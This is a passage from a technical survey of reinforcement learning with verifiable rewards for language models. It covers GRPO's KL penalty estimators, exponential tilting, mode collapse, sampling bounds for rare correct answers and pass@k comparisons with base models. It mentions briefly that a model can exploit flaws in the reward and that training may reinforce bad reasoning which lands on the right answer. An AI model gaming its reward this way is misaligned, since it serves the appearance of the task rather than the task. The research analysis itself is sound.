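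Neither change alone is enough to reach the tilted optimum. If we remove only the division by the standard deviation, the large-group fixed point in the 10% example is 96.4%, because the penalty still has its KL arguments in the opposite order. If we correct only the penalty, the success rate goes to 100%. As the success rate rises towards it, the standard deviation shrinks, which strengthens the normalised reward faster than the penalty grows. In this example, training can stop below 100% only when β exceeds about 0.7.

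A developer could also keep the opposite-order penalty and change the reward. With unnormalised rewards, the optimum under that penalty is β·π0(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the transformed reward for which the ordinary KL penalty has the same optimum, and shows that the transformation stretches differences between high rewards. But Λ depends on the prompt, so no single fixed transformation works for every prompt.

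### One divergence, several gradients

Two common estimators of KL(π‖π0) are K1, which is log(π(y)/π0(y)), and K3, which is GRPO's k(y). Both are unbiased, but an unbiased estimator can still produce the wrong gradient. Changing the model changes both the estimate for each answer and how often each answer appears. If a developer puts the estimator in the loss, automatic differentiation captures only the change in the estimate, and if the developer subtracts it from the reward, the policy gradient captures only the change in frequency.

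Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, derived the average gradient for each combination and tested all four on language models.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training on fresh rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | that of KL(π‖π0), as intended | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | that of KL(π‖π0) minus an opposite-order term | collapse |
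| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | that of the opposite-order KL, token by token | stable |

K1 in the loss applies no penalty on average, but it adds noise. K3 in the reward can push an answer's probability further from its value under the base model. Suppose an answer had a probability of 10% under the base model and has fallen to 1%. K1 is then −2.3, so subtracting β times K1 gives the answer a bonus that helps it recover. K3 is +6.7, so the same subtraction lowers the answer's reward and makes it even rarer. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) identifies a related problem in its own method. K3 is never negative, so using it to assign credit to tokens can only penalize them.

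The token-by-token qualification for GRPO also applies to Vojnovic and Yun's result, which treats an answer as a single choice. GRPO implementations usually compute K3 for each token, given the text the current model has written so far, so the penalty matches KL(π0‖π) at each token but not exactly over whole answers.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics questions, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every setting. K1 in the loss destabilised Llama at every setting except 0.1. Both of the stable combinations improved as β fell, and K1 in the reward scored higher than GRPO's K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was:

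| Model | Mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

They also put each estimator in the reward and the loss at once, which gives the intended gradient for both K1 and K3. In a 150-step run with Qwen at β = 0.1, all three versions with the intended gradient outperformed K3 in the loss alone.

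These results support using the intended gradient, but they do not show that it brought the models closer to the tilt, because the tests measured accuracy rather than the distribution of answers. Part of the gain may also come from a difference in penalty strength, since the same β does not restrain the models equally when the two penalties measure different divergences. Shah and colleagues compared the trained models' entropy and their divergence from the base model, but neither measure explained the gap.

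### When the penalty is dropped

Many RLVR recipes leave out the KL penalty, and Shah and colleagues report that the usual reasons are that it restricts exploration and takes up memory. In their test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, Qwen3-4B-Instruct did best without the penalty. Training without it was less reliable when rollouts came from outdated copies of the model, as happens in large asynchronous systems. In those runs, using the K1 estimator in the reward kept training stable, as did using the K3 estimator in the loss.

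Without a KL penalty, every distribution over right answers is optimal, so the starting point and the path of training determine which one GRPO reaches. For a single prompt and large groups, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the speed of every logit by the same number, so unpenalised GRPO passes through the same distributions as the ordinary gradient at a different pace. By the time it reaches 99% accuracy in the three-answer problem, the odds of the common right answer against the rare one have grown from 100:1 to about 2,940:1. The error rate then falls as 1/t² instead of 1/t, so the rare answer disappears sooner. With many prompts, however, the division changes the path, because it gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves.

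GRPO's penalty would eventually restore the odds of 100 to 1. It raises the logit of answer y at an average rate of β(π0(y) − π(y)), and this rate does not vanish as y becomes rare, unlike that of the ordinary KL penalty. But GRPO estimates the penalty's gradient from rollouts, and the estimate raises the logit of y only if some rollout contains y.

### Resetting the reference

Some developers keep a penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current one, as the training of the ProRL models did. If each stretch between resets reaches its own tilt, it multiplies the weights by another factor of exp(r(y)/β), so after n stretches

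πn(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(n·r(y)/β)

This is the tilt of the original base model at β/n. At β = 0.04, a rewarded behaviour that starts with a probability of one in 10 trillion reaches 0.7% after one stretch. After two, it is absent from only about one in 520 million samples. GRPO's fixed point also compounds, but by a different rule. In the large-group example with a 10% base rate, the error rate falls from one in 770 after the first stretch to about one in 370 million after the second.

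Resets also make errors permanent. If the first stretch ends with odds of 2,940 to 1 between two right answers, the ideal solution for the next stretch preserves those odds, because the original 100 to 1 no longer appears in the objective. Resets therefore weaken the penalty's pull toward the original model, which fits an earlier finding, cited by Shah and colleagues, that regular resets can close the performance gap between penalised and unpenalised training.

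Image generators have the same problem. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that if the reference follows the current model too closely, the model can keep drifting and exploit flaws in the reward more heavily. Part of their remedy is a second penalty for moving away from the fixed pretrained model. In an idealised version with exact optimisation, repeated resets then converge to the tilt of the original model at β₂, the weight of this second penalty, instead of compounding without limit.

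### When the optimum itself is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimum can itself be narrow, so a run that loses variety may have reached its target exactly. Developers often take a loss of variety after reinforcement learning as a sign that training went wrong.

Their argument uses the odds between two answers under the tilt:

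π*(y1)/π*(y2) = (π0(y1)/π0(y2))·exp((r(y1) − r(y2))/β)

The exponential greatly magnifies small differences in reward. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 × 10⁴³, and a formatting bonus of 0.01 multiplies them by about 22,000. The optimum then puts almost all its probability on the top-scoring answers, and better optimisation would only bring the model closer to it.

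When answers have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's odds between them, so lowering β cannot produce an even mixture. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution diverse only if all high-reward answers have high probability. By that standard, an optimum with odds of 100 to 1 between two right answers has collapsed, but the base model's odds between them were already 100 to 1, and the tilt has only removed the wrong answers.

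This distinction lets us tell the two explanations apart. If all right answers earn the same reward but the odds between them are more uneven after training than in the base model, the optimum did not cause the narrowing. In its ICLR 2026 version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* claims that the objective causes collapse whatever algorithm optimises it. When rewards are equal, this is true only if the base model already strongly favoured one kind of right answer.

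In one of their own experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary KL-penalised runs ended up giving only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model preferred. Because the rewards were equal, exponential tilting would have kept the base model's odds, so it can explain the collapse only if those odds were already extreme. It cannot explain any run that settled on 2, which would reverse the base model's preference. Sampling noise, combined with the ordinary gradient's tendency to favour whichever answer is ahead, could produce either outcome.

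GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a new target. Their method, MARA, picks a high-reward answer z that the base model finds likely and gives every other sufficiently good answer y the reward

r(z) + β·(log π0(z) − log π0(y))

The bonus for rarity exactly cancels the base model's preference, so all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. In the test with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced a nearly even mixture without losing accuracy. This shows that training responds to the changed reward, but it doesn't establish why the ordinary runs collapsed, because the bonus also counteracts the gradient's bias towards common answers.

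A network's limits can cause narrowing even when the ideal solution is broad. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that cannot represent the base model conditioned on being right, so only imperfect distributions are available. Moving from one distribution to another improves the objective if the gain in accuracy, divided by β, exceeds the increase in KL(π‖π0). At β = 0.001, a gain of one percentage point offsets an increase of 10 in the divergence. If the right answers were equally likely to begin with, discarding all but one in 22,000 of them would increase the divergence by about that much. With a penalty this weak, the best distribution the network can represent may therefore be a narrow one that makes slightly fewer mistakes.

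## How many samples it takes to learn an answer the base model rarely gives

In the large-group calculation, GRPO raises even a one-in-a-billion right answer to 99.84%. A real run can start on that path only after a right answer turns up in a group. A zero-success prompt, for which none of the current rollouts is correct, gives GRPO only advantages of zero, as does a prompt for which every rollout is right. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G rollouts therefore gives a usable signal with probability

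1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

At p = 0.0001 and G = 8, a group is usable about 0.08% of the time, or once in 1,250 visits to the prompt. Larger groups do not reduce the average number of rollouts per success, which is about 10,000 at this p. A group of 16 is usable about once in 625 visits, but each visit uses twice as many rollouts.

Few runs visit a single prompt that often, but a training set can contain many such prompts. Visiting 10,000 of them ten times each would yield about 80 usable groups, and the updates from those groups may also help on the other prompts.

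### What repeated failure rules out

After 1,024 failures in a row, the 3/n rule puts the 95% upper limit on p, the chance of success per sample, at about 0.29%. Training prospects can differ greatly among the values of p below this limit.

| Success rate | Chance of no success in 1,024 attempts | Visits per usable group of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.003% | 13 |
| 0.29% | 5% | 43 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 1,250 |
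| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 125 million |

A developer who sees 1,024 failures can practically rule out the first row but cannot tell the last two rows apart. The limit applies only to a problem chosen in advance, not to one chosen because the model failed on it. If the model had a 0.3% success rate on each of 1,000 problems, it would fail all 1,024 attempts on about 46 of them.

Training often uses far smaller sampling budgets. In *LatentRevise*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) gave two models about 14,000 mathematics questions, with 32 attempts at each. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every attempt on 6,580 questions (46.6%), and Qwen3-8B-Base did so on 3,642 (25.8%). The researchers trained each model with GRPO on those questions alone. The table gives average single-attempt accuracy on four mathematics tests.

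| Model | Before training | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 16.1% | 14.7% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 18.2% | 19.4% | 21.0% |

Thirty-two failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.9%, so the model could probably solve some of these problems a few percent of the time. At a rate of 5%, a third of groups of eight would be usable. The modest gains show that a problem can still be useful for training after 32 failures, but they are little evidence about problems with a success rate of one in a million. Guo and colleagues' own method also learns from failed rollouts, by revising them into correct ones.

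### Small gradients even with perfect sampling

More samples would not remove the whole difficulty, because the exact gradient is also small when success is rare. For rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward on a prompt is p, and its gradient is

∇p = p · E[∇log π(y) | y is correct]

The average on the right is bounded for a given network and answer length, so the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to p.

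*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result for any reward between −1 and 1. The size of a prompt's gradient is at most a constant times σ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers. The bound does not depend on the average reward, so a model whose answers are all equally mediocre gets almost no gradient to improve them. The same bound holds at the start of each PPO iteration. The Adam optimiser does not help much, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and the share from a prompt with small σ remains negligible.

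To separate this effect from a shortage of samples, they used image and text classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the gradient exactly. They trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was not among those the model had learned to give. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning on the correct label did so quickly. For a simplified linear model, they proved that reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to 1/σ², while supervised training needs only ln(1/σ). At p = 0.0001, σ is about 0.01, so these terms are 10,000 and 4.6.

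The paper's language-model experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are very small by current standards. Three of the seven benchmark datasets had many prompts for which the reward was low on average and barely varied. On one of these, a set of questions about stories, PPO alone reached a test reward of 0.12, compared with 0.54 when supervised training came first. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses did not raise the training reward. But after a short supervised phase with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps, PPO reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full phase.

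Supervised training escapes the problem because it follows the gradient of log p, which is ∇p/p, so the small factor cancels. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings this objective to tasks where the model must find the right answer by sampling. It starts from the identity

log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of the sum, while the proposed method keeps about as many terms as there are rollouts. In practice it divides each advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. With N rollouts, the method weights a prompt's gradient by

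(1 − (1 − p)^(N−1))/p

on average. For p = 0.0001 and N = 16 this is about 15, whereas GRPO's weight is about 3.9 and the exact gradient of log p has a weight of 10,000. When no rollout succeeds, the new method makes no update either. Reweighting therefore gives more influence to a rare success once the model has found it, but does not make finding it any more likely.

### The base model barrier

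Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu formalize these difficulties in a theorem about how many rewards an algorithm must request. Their model generates an answer of N tokens, choosing each from k possibilities. A fixed function converts the prompt and the text so far into features, and training changes only the weights of a final linear layer. Each prompt has one correct answer, which earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.

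They also assume that some weight vector of length 1 scores the right next token higher than any alternative by at least a margin γ at every step of the correct answer. This guarantees that the model can represent a solution, so any failure to learn comes from the search.

The analysed update is a simple policy gradient without a baseline:

w ← w + η · r · ∇log p_w(y | x)

where w is the vector of weights, η the learning rate and r the reward. Failed rollouts change nothing. Suppose the policy that produces the rollouts gives the right answer with probability at least α on some fixed share of prompts. With one rollout per prompt, the average success rate on those prompts reaches 1 − ε after about 1/(αγ²ε) updates. A version that retries failed prompts needs only about

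(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

reward requests, up to logarithmic factors. The factor 1/γ² is roughly the number of corrections that the perceptron, a classical learning algorithm, needs on data with the same margin, and finding a correct answer to learn from takes about 1/α draws. For γ = 0.1 and a target error of 1%, the formula gives about a million requests at α = 0.0001 and 100 billion at α = 10⁻⁹.

Real prompts vary in difficulty, so Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the Likelihood Quantile. At level ε, it is the value that the base model's probability of answering correctly falls below on a share ε of prompts. A model with an average error of ε can still fail on roughly the hardest ε of prompts, but it must learn the rest. The number of reward requests therefore grows as one over this quantile, up to a maximum of about k^N, the number of possible answers.

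Suppose the base model has at least a 1% chance of success on 95% of prompts but does no better than random guessing on the other 5%. Training can reduce the average error towards 5% with a modest number of samples, because 1/α is at most 100. Reducing it well below 5% requires learning the remaining prompts, on which a random guess succeeds once in k^N attempts. With k = 32 possible tokens and an answer length of N = 128, k^N is about 5 × 10¹⁹².

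A better algorithm can't avoid this in every case. For any method that learns from outcome rewards and can consult the base model, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu construct a problem on which it needs about as many requests as their own algorithm does. A better pretraining method can't always avoid it either. In the worst case, pretraining needs about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples before the quantile at level ε rises above random guessing. With slightly more, supervised training alone brings the error down to about ε, which leaves little for training on outcome rewards to improve.

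### Rewarding each correct step

The exponential appears because the model earns an outcome reward only if it gets all N tokens right in the same attempt. A process reward checks the answer after each token, so the model can try tokens at the first position until one is right, then keep it and move on to the next. The expected numbers of tries at each position then add up instead of multiplying. For an answer with 20 tokens and two choices for each, random guessing needs about a million complete attempts on average without feedback on each token, but only about 40 checks with it.

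Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that with process rewards, about (Nk + 1/ε)/γ² reward requests suffice even when the base model guesses at random. For an answer of N = 128 tokens with k = 32 choices each, Nk is 4,096. A base model that gives the right next token a reasonable probability after a correct beginning reduces k, even if it almost never completes the whole answer.

They tested the contrast in a simulation with those dimensions. The prompts came from 32 clusters, and after supervised pretraining the model's probability of a correct answer was below 10⁻¹² at the centres of four clusters. They then ran 4,000 steps of on-policy training, each with 1,024 fresh prompts. With outcome rewards, the success rate on the four hard clusters stayed at zero and the overall test error levelled off. With process rewards, the average success rate on these clusters rose and the test error kept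 falling.

The result with outcome rewards was almost certain from the start. About 512,000 of the prompts came from the hard clusters, so with one rollout each, the chance of even one success at the initial success rates was less than one in a million. Only learning from the other clusters could have helped, but the prompt features barely overlapped between clusters, so the model could transfer only what it learned about how each token affects the next. The simulation shows what happens when a model learns little about hard prompts from easy ones, but not how often this is true of real problems.

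A process reward also provides far more information than an outcome reward, because it requires a checker that can determine whether a partial answer is right. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume an accurate checker and leave open how to learn one efficiently. Curricula and staged rewards are other ways to provide intermediate successes.

### How far the theorem carries

The worst-case lower bounds prove that some problem sets are exponentially hard to learn from outcome rewards, but they don't establish whether mathematics or programming is among them. With frozen features, training cannot find a new representation that makes hard prompts resemble easy ones. A real network's features change during training, and a skill it learns on easy problems may raise its success rate on a hard problem from one in a million to one in a thousand before it has ever solved that problem.

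Assuming a single correct response also overstates how hard the search usually is. A mathematics checker accepts any chain of reasoning that ends in the right answer, so α should be the total probability of all accepted responses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right once in 1,000 attempts on average, however long the reasoning is. Guessing therefore earns some rewards, but training may then reinforce bad reasoning that happened to end in the right number.

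Answer length still matters when every step must be right, but how much depends on the base model. If the model makes an acceptable choice 99% of the time at each of 1,000 steps and can't recover from mistakes, it completes the answer about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Both success rates fall exponentially with length, but only the first is so low that most GRPO groups would contain no correct answer and provide no learning signal.

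Most of the guarantees also assume that some rollouts come from a fixed mixture of the base model and random guessing. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a weaker guarantee for fully on-policy training. If the base model's average success rate is 30%, training can make the model nearly perfect on close to 30% of prompts, in a number of steps that grows only linearly with answer length. They expect that the number of steps could be reduced, and the result does not show that training must fail on the other 70%.

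As evidence from real models, they compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 mathematics problems, with 64 attempts at each. Post-training raised the Likelihood Quantile over much of its range, but at the lowest levels both models had an estimated quantile of zero. They interpret this as a failure to extend the model's support. However, 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%, far above the exponentially small rates in the theorem. The quantile also measures only how many problems a model fails, so the two models could have failed on different ones.

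### The sampling cost of the tilt itself

The barrier theorem measures accuracy and has no KL penalty. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, instead measure how far a trained policy falls short of the tilted optimum on the penalised objective J. They relate the cost to the largest factor by which the tilt raises any answer's probability:

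C = max π*(y)/π0(y)

C is called the coverage coefficient, but it does not measure the share of problems solved. The tilt can multiply an answer's probability by at most exp(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards, so C cannot exceed that value. For the one-in-a-billion behaviour at β = 0.04, C is about 986 million, which is also the average number of draws rejection sampling needs to produce one answer from the tilt.

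Foster and colleagues count draws from the model separately from requests for rewards. Their lower bound uses a single prompt with one hidden high-reward answer. An algorithm can look for it by drawing about C answers from the base model. It can also search for parameters that make the answer likely, but this takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of features. Unless the algorithm requests rewards for a large fraction of all possible answers, it must therefore make at least about

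min(C, exp(1/(2β)))

draws when rewards range from 0 to 1 and there are enough features. At β = 0.04, the second term is about 268,000, so the proven minimum is far below 986 million.

The number of reward requests can be much smaller than the number of draws. Online DPO, a standard method that learns from the answers its current policy produces, can need about as many requests as draws. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of answers from the base model but requests rewards only when the difference between the two answers' features is sufficiently new. The limited number of features limits how many differences can be new, so the number of reward requests does not grow with C. The algorithm then fits a reward model and uses rejection sampling from the base model to produce answers.

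This helps when each reward requires a human judgement or a slow proof check. It helps much less in RLVR when an automatic check is quick and generating a long answer takes a lot of compute. The policy it returns reaches the tilt's distribution but needs up to about C draws to produce each answer, so the rare answer takes no less compute to generate. Under a standard assumption from complexity theory, Foster and colleagues prove that methods that explore only with policies from the trained model's own family can't in general keep both reward requests and computing time low. Their proof covers linear softmax models, and they leave general neural networks as an open problem.

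They also show that learning from outcome rewards does not always take exponentially many samples. The tilt might raise the probability of each token by at most a factor of two and still make a complete 100-token answer 2¹⁰⁰ times more likely. A second algorithm returns to partial answers and explores from there, and the number of samples it needs depends on the factor per token. It needs no reward for partial answers, but it requires the tilt to have the same token-by-token linear form as the model. The features must therefore already contain enough information to predict how promising a partial answer is, an assumption that the barrier theorem does not make. Foster and colleagues regard this algorithm as a proof of concept because the number of samples it needs grows much faster with the other quantities in the problem than it does for SpannerSampling.

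## The 2025 Tsinghua study: base models catch up when allowed many attempts

The bounds on sample counts suggest that reinforcement learning will mostly strengthen answers that the base model already gives fairly often. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), based mainly at Tsinghua University, looked for this pattern by giving RLVR-trained models and their base models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew and usually ended ahead. The paper appeared in April 2025 and was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS that year.

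### Where the curves cross

Most of the trained models came from open projects that had already released them.

| Field | Starting model | Trained model | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRLZoo versions | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-32B | Oat-Zero-7B, DAPO-32B | AIME 2024 |
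| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | CodeR1-Zero | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Programming | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepCoder-14B | LiveCodeBench |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | trained by Yue and colleagues | MathVista, MathVision |

The SimpleRLZoo project used GRPO on school and competition mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. For programming and image problems, the starting models had already been trained to follow instructions or imitate a stronger model, because reinforcement learning on a raw pretrained model tends to be unstable on these problems.

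Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with nucleus sampling at 95%, and allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer in most tests. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples. This put the base models at a disadvantage, since without examples they often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. Each model had 1,024 attempts at each AIME and AMC problem, and 128 at each problem in most other mathematics tests.

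On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions with free-form answers, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO led their base models by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but eventually fell behind. The programming and image tests gave similar curves.

A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose training raises the success rate from 10% to 60% on half of the problems and lowers it from 2% to 0.1% on the other half. Pass@1 then rises from 6% to 30%, while pass@128 falls from 96% to 56%. The gain in pass@1 comes from the easier problems. The base model already solved nearly all of those within 128 attempts, so at large k only the losses on the harder problems affect the score.

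The tilted distribution cannot produce such a crossing on its training problems, because it raises the success rate, and therefore pass@k at every k, on every problem that the base model solves sometimes but not always. The same is true of GRPO's large-group fixed point at β = 0.04, except on problems that the base model almost always solves. A fall in pass@k on training problems is therefore direct evidence that a run did not reach its theoretical optimum. On test problems, a fall could also mean that what the model learned in training transferred badly.

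Some of Yue and colleagues' own results do not support the claim that base models end ahead on every benchmark. In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms and measured pass@256. On MATH500, all six trained models scored between 96.4% and 97.4%, compared with 96.2% for the base model. These differences are at most six problems out of 500, so the result is better described as a tie. With longer GRPO training, the score fell to 95.4%.

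### Were the trained model's answers already there?

The base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its SimpleRLZoo version solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model missed. These counts depend on the sampling budget, and later work examined the gains and losses question by question. On Minerva, training moved many problems from low success rates to nearly 100%, but it also increased the number the model never solved.

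To test whether the trained model's reasoning was new, Yue and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T)·Σ log π0(y_t | prompt and earlier tokens))

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer. The researchers randomly picked two AIME 2024 problems and drew 16 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B and from its trained version. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for its own answers, meaning it assigned them relatively high probability per token. They concluded that the reasoning paths of trained models already exist in the base model's distribution.

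This is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. It covers only two problems, and perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide a rare but decisive step. If one token in a 1,000-token answer becomes a thousand times less likely, so does the whole answer, but its perplexity rises by only 0.7%. An answer can therefore have ordinary perplexity even if the base model would almost never complete it. Every token sequence has positive probability under a softmax model, so how often the base model takes a path matters more than whether the path exists.

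The low perplexities could fit either the tilt or a narrower distribution. If correct answers generally have lower perplexity under the base model than wrong ones, removing the wrong answers would lower the average perplexity even if the relative probabilities of the correct answers stayed the same. Comparing the trained model's answers with only the base model's correct answers would help separate the two explanations.

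### The sampling efficiency gap as a distance from the tilt

Yue and colleagues also compared the trained model's success in one attempt with the base model's success over many. Their measure, the sampling efficiency gap, is the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, without a KL penalty, and tested on another 821. Each batch had 128 prompts, with 8 rollouts per prompt.

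The reported gaps on the test problems range from 42.6 points for RLOO to 43.9 for GRPO, but the detailed scores imply a slightly wider range, from 41.0 for RLOO to 45.3 for ReMax. RLOO and ReMax are policy-gradient methods that differ from GRPO mainly in the baseline they subtract from the reward. All six algorithms left a gap of more than 40 points, so the choice among them made little difference.

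The gap also roughly measures the distance from the tilted optimum. These runs had no penalty, so the natural comparison is the tilt with β close to zero, which would solve on the first attempt nearly every problem the base model can solve. Its pass@1 would be at least about as high as the base model's pass@256, and probably higher, because it would also solve problems the base model solves only once in 10,000 attempts.

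However, the tilt for a prompt depends on the rewards for that prompt, and training doesn't use the rewards for the test problems. Part of the gap of more than 40 points is therefore a failure to generalise rather than to optimise. We can compare the training and test problems using the scores for longer GRPO training. All figures are percentages, and each gap is the difference from the base model's pass@256 on the same problems.

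| GRPO steps | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Training gap | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 57.3 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 58.9 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 41.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 44.0 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 42.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 40.8 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but only by about three points on the test problems. By the end, the training gap had shrunk to 24.7 points, which is the better estimate of how far the run was from the ideal on the problems it was optimising. That is still a large shortfall in accuracy, and pass@256 on those problems fell by 2.9 points, whereas the tilt would have raised it. One explanation is that the model keeps training on problems it already solves.

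The number of rollouts may account for part of the remaining training gap. In 450 steps of 128 prompts, the run visited each of the 2,000 training problems about 29 times, for a total of about 230 rollouts per problem. A problem that the base model solves once in 256 attempts would yield about one usable group in the whole run if its success rate stayed the same. The algorithm DAPO replaces groups that are all correct or all incorrect, which takes three to six times as many samples per batch. It reached a pass@1 of 31.4% on the training problems, compared with 26.1% for GRPO after 150 steps, but its lead on the test problems was only 1.4 points.

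A smaller gap would not prove that the model had reached the tilt, because Yue and colleagues' accuracy scores do not measure the proportions among right answers. In the three-answer problem, ordinary gradient ascent reached 99% accuracy, but its odds between the two right answers were nearly 30 times more uneven than the tilt's.

### More rollouts, more randomness and a small penalty

Yue and colleagues tried three changes that might have kept more of the base model's range. One was to increase the group size from 8 to 32 rollouts, which raised pass@k slightly at large k, though the base model still overtook the trained one. We would expect this improvement, since larger groups find rare successes more often. But the larger groups took so much compute that this run stopped after 220 steps, and its pass@1 was lower. Since pass@256 fell as GRPO training continued, some of the benefit may have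 come from stopping earlier.

They also tested whether the trained model fell behind only because its sampling was less random. Training usually lowers a model's entropy, the randomness of its next-token choices, so they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched that of the base model at temperature 0.6. On AMC problems, this required a temperature of 0.9. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. A higher temperature spreads probability over all the alternatives at each token, good and bad, so matching the base model's entropy does not restore the particular solutions that training has made rare.

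Adding GRPO's KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, the opposite of what developers usually want from the penalty. A coefficient this small hardly restrains the tilt, so the theory gives little reason to expect the penalty to protect pass@128. But the theory does not predict a lower pass@128 either, and a comparison at one value of β provides little evidence about stronger penalties.

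### Why distillation gives a different result

Distillation trains a model on answers written by a stronger one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after supervised training on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues found that the distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tested. But as k grew, the base model overtook Oat-Zero, which was trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning. They conclude that distillation can introduce new reasoning patterns and that current RLVR does not.

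In distillation, the teacher supplies the solutions, so the student can learn from answers it would almost never find by sampling. The student also moves towards the teacher's distribution instead of a reweighted version of its own.

But supervised training does not extend a model's range on its own, as Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) help to show in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on solutions written by DAPO-32B, a model made by applying reinforcement learning to the same Qwen2.5-32B. The student nearly matched DAPO-32B both on single attempts and over many attempts. The wider range of the DeepSeek distillation therefore probably reflects a teacher that could solve more problems.

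### Sharpening the base model without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might achieve something similar. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales:

p_α(y) ∝ π0(y)^α

For α above 1, likely answers gain probability and unlikely ones lose it. Karan and Du used α = 4. Their method needs no training, reward or answer checker.

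Lowering the temperature does something similar, but one token at a time. Suppose a model begins with token A 44% of the time and then always continues the same way. The other 56% of the time, it begins with B and splits evenly between two continuations. Squaring the first-token probabilities favours B, by 0.31 to 0.19, but squaring the probabilities of complete answers favours A, by 0.19 to 0.16, because each answer that begins with B is less likely than the one that begins with A. The power distribution therefore takes into account what can follow each first token.

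Computing it exactly would require a sum over all possible answers, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities. Their sampler writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature. It then chooses a random position anywhere in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and accepts the new version y′ in place of the old version y with probability

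min(1, [π0(y′)^α·q(y|y′)] / [π0(y)^α·q(y′|y)])

where q is the probability of proposing one version from the other. After ten such attempts, it adds the next block. With enough steps, the samples would follow the power distribution.

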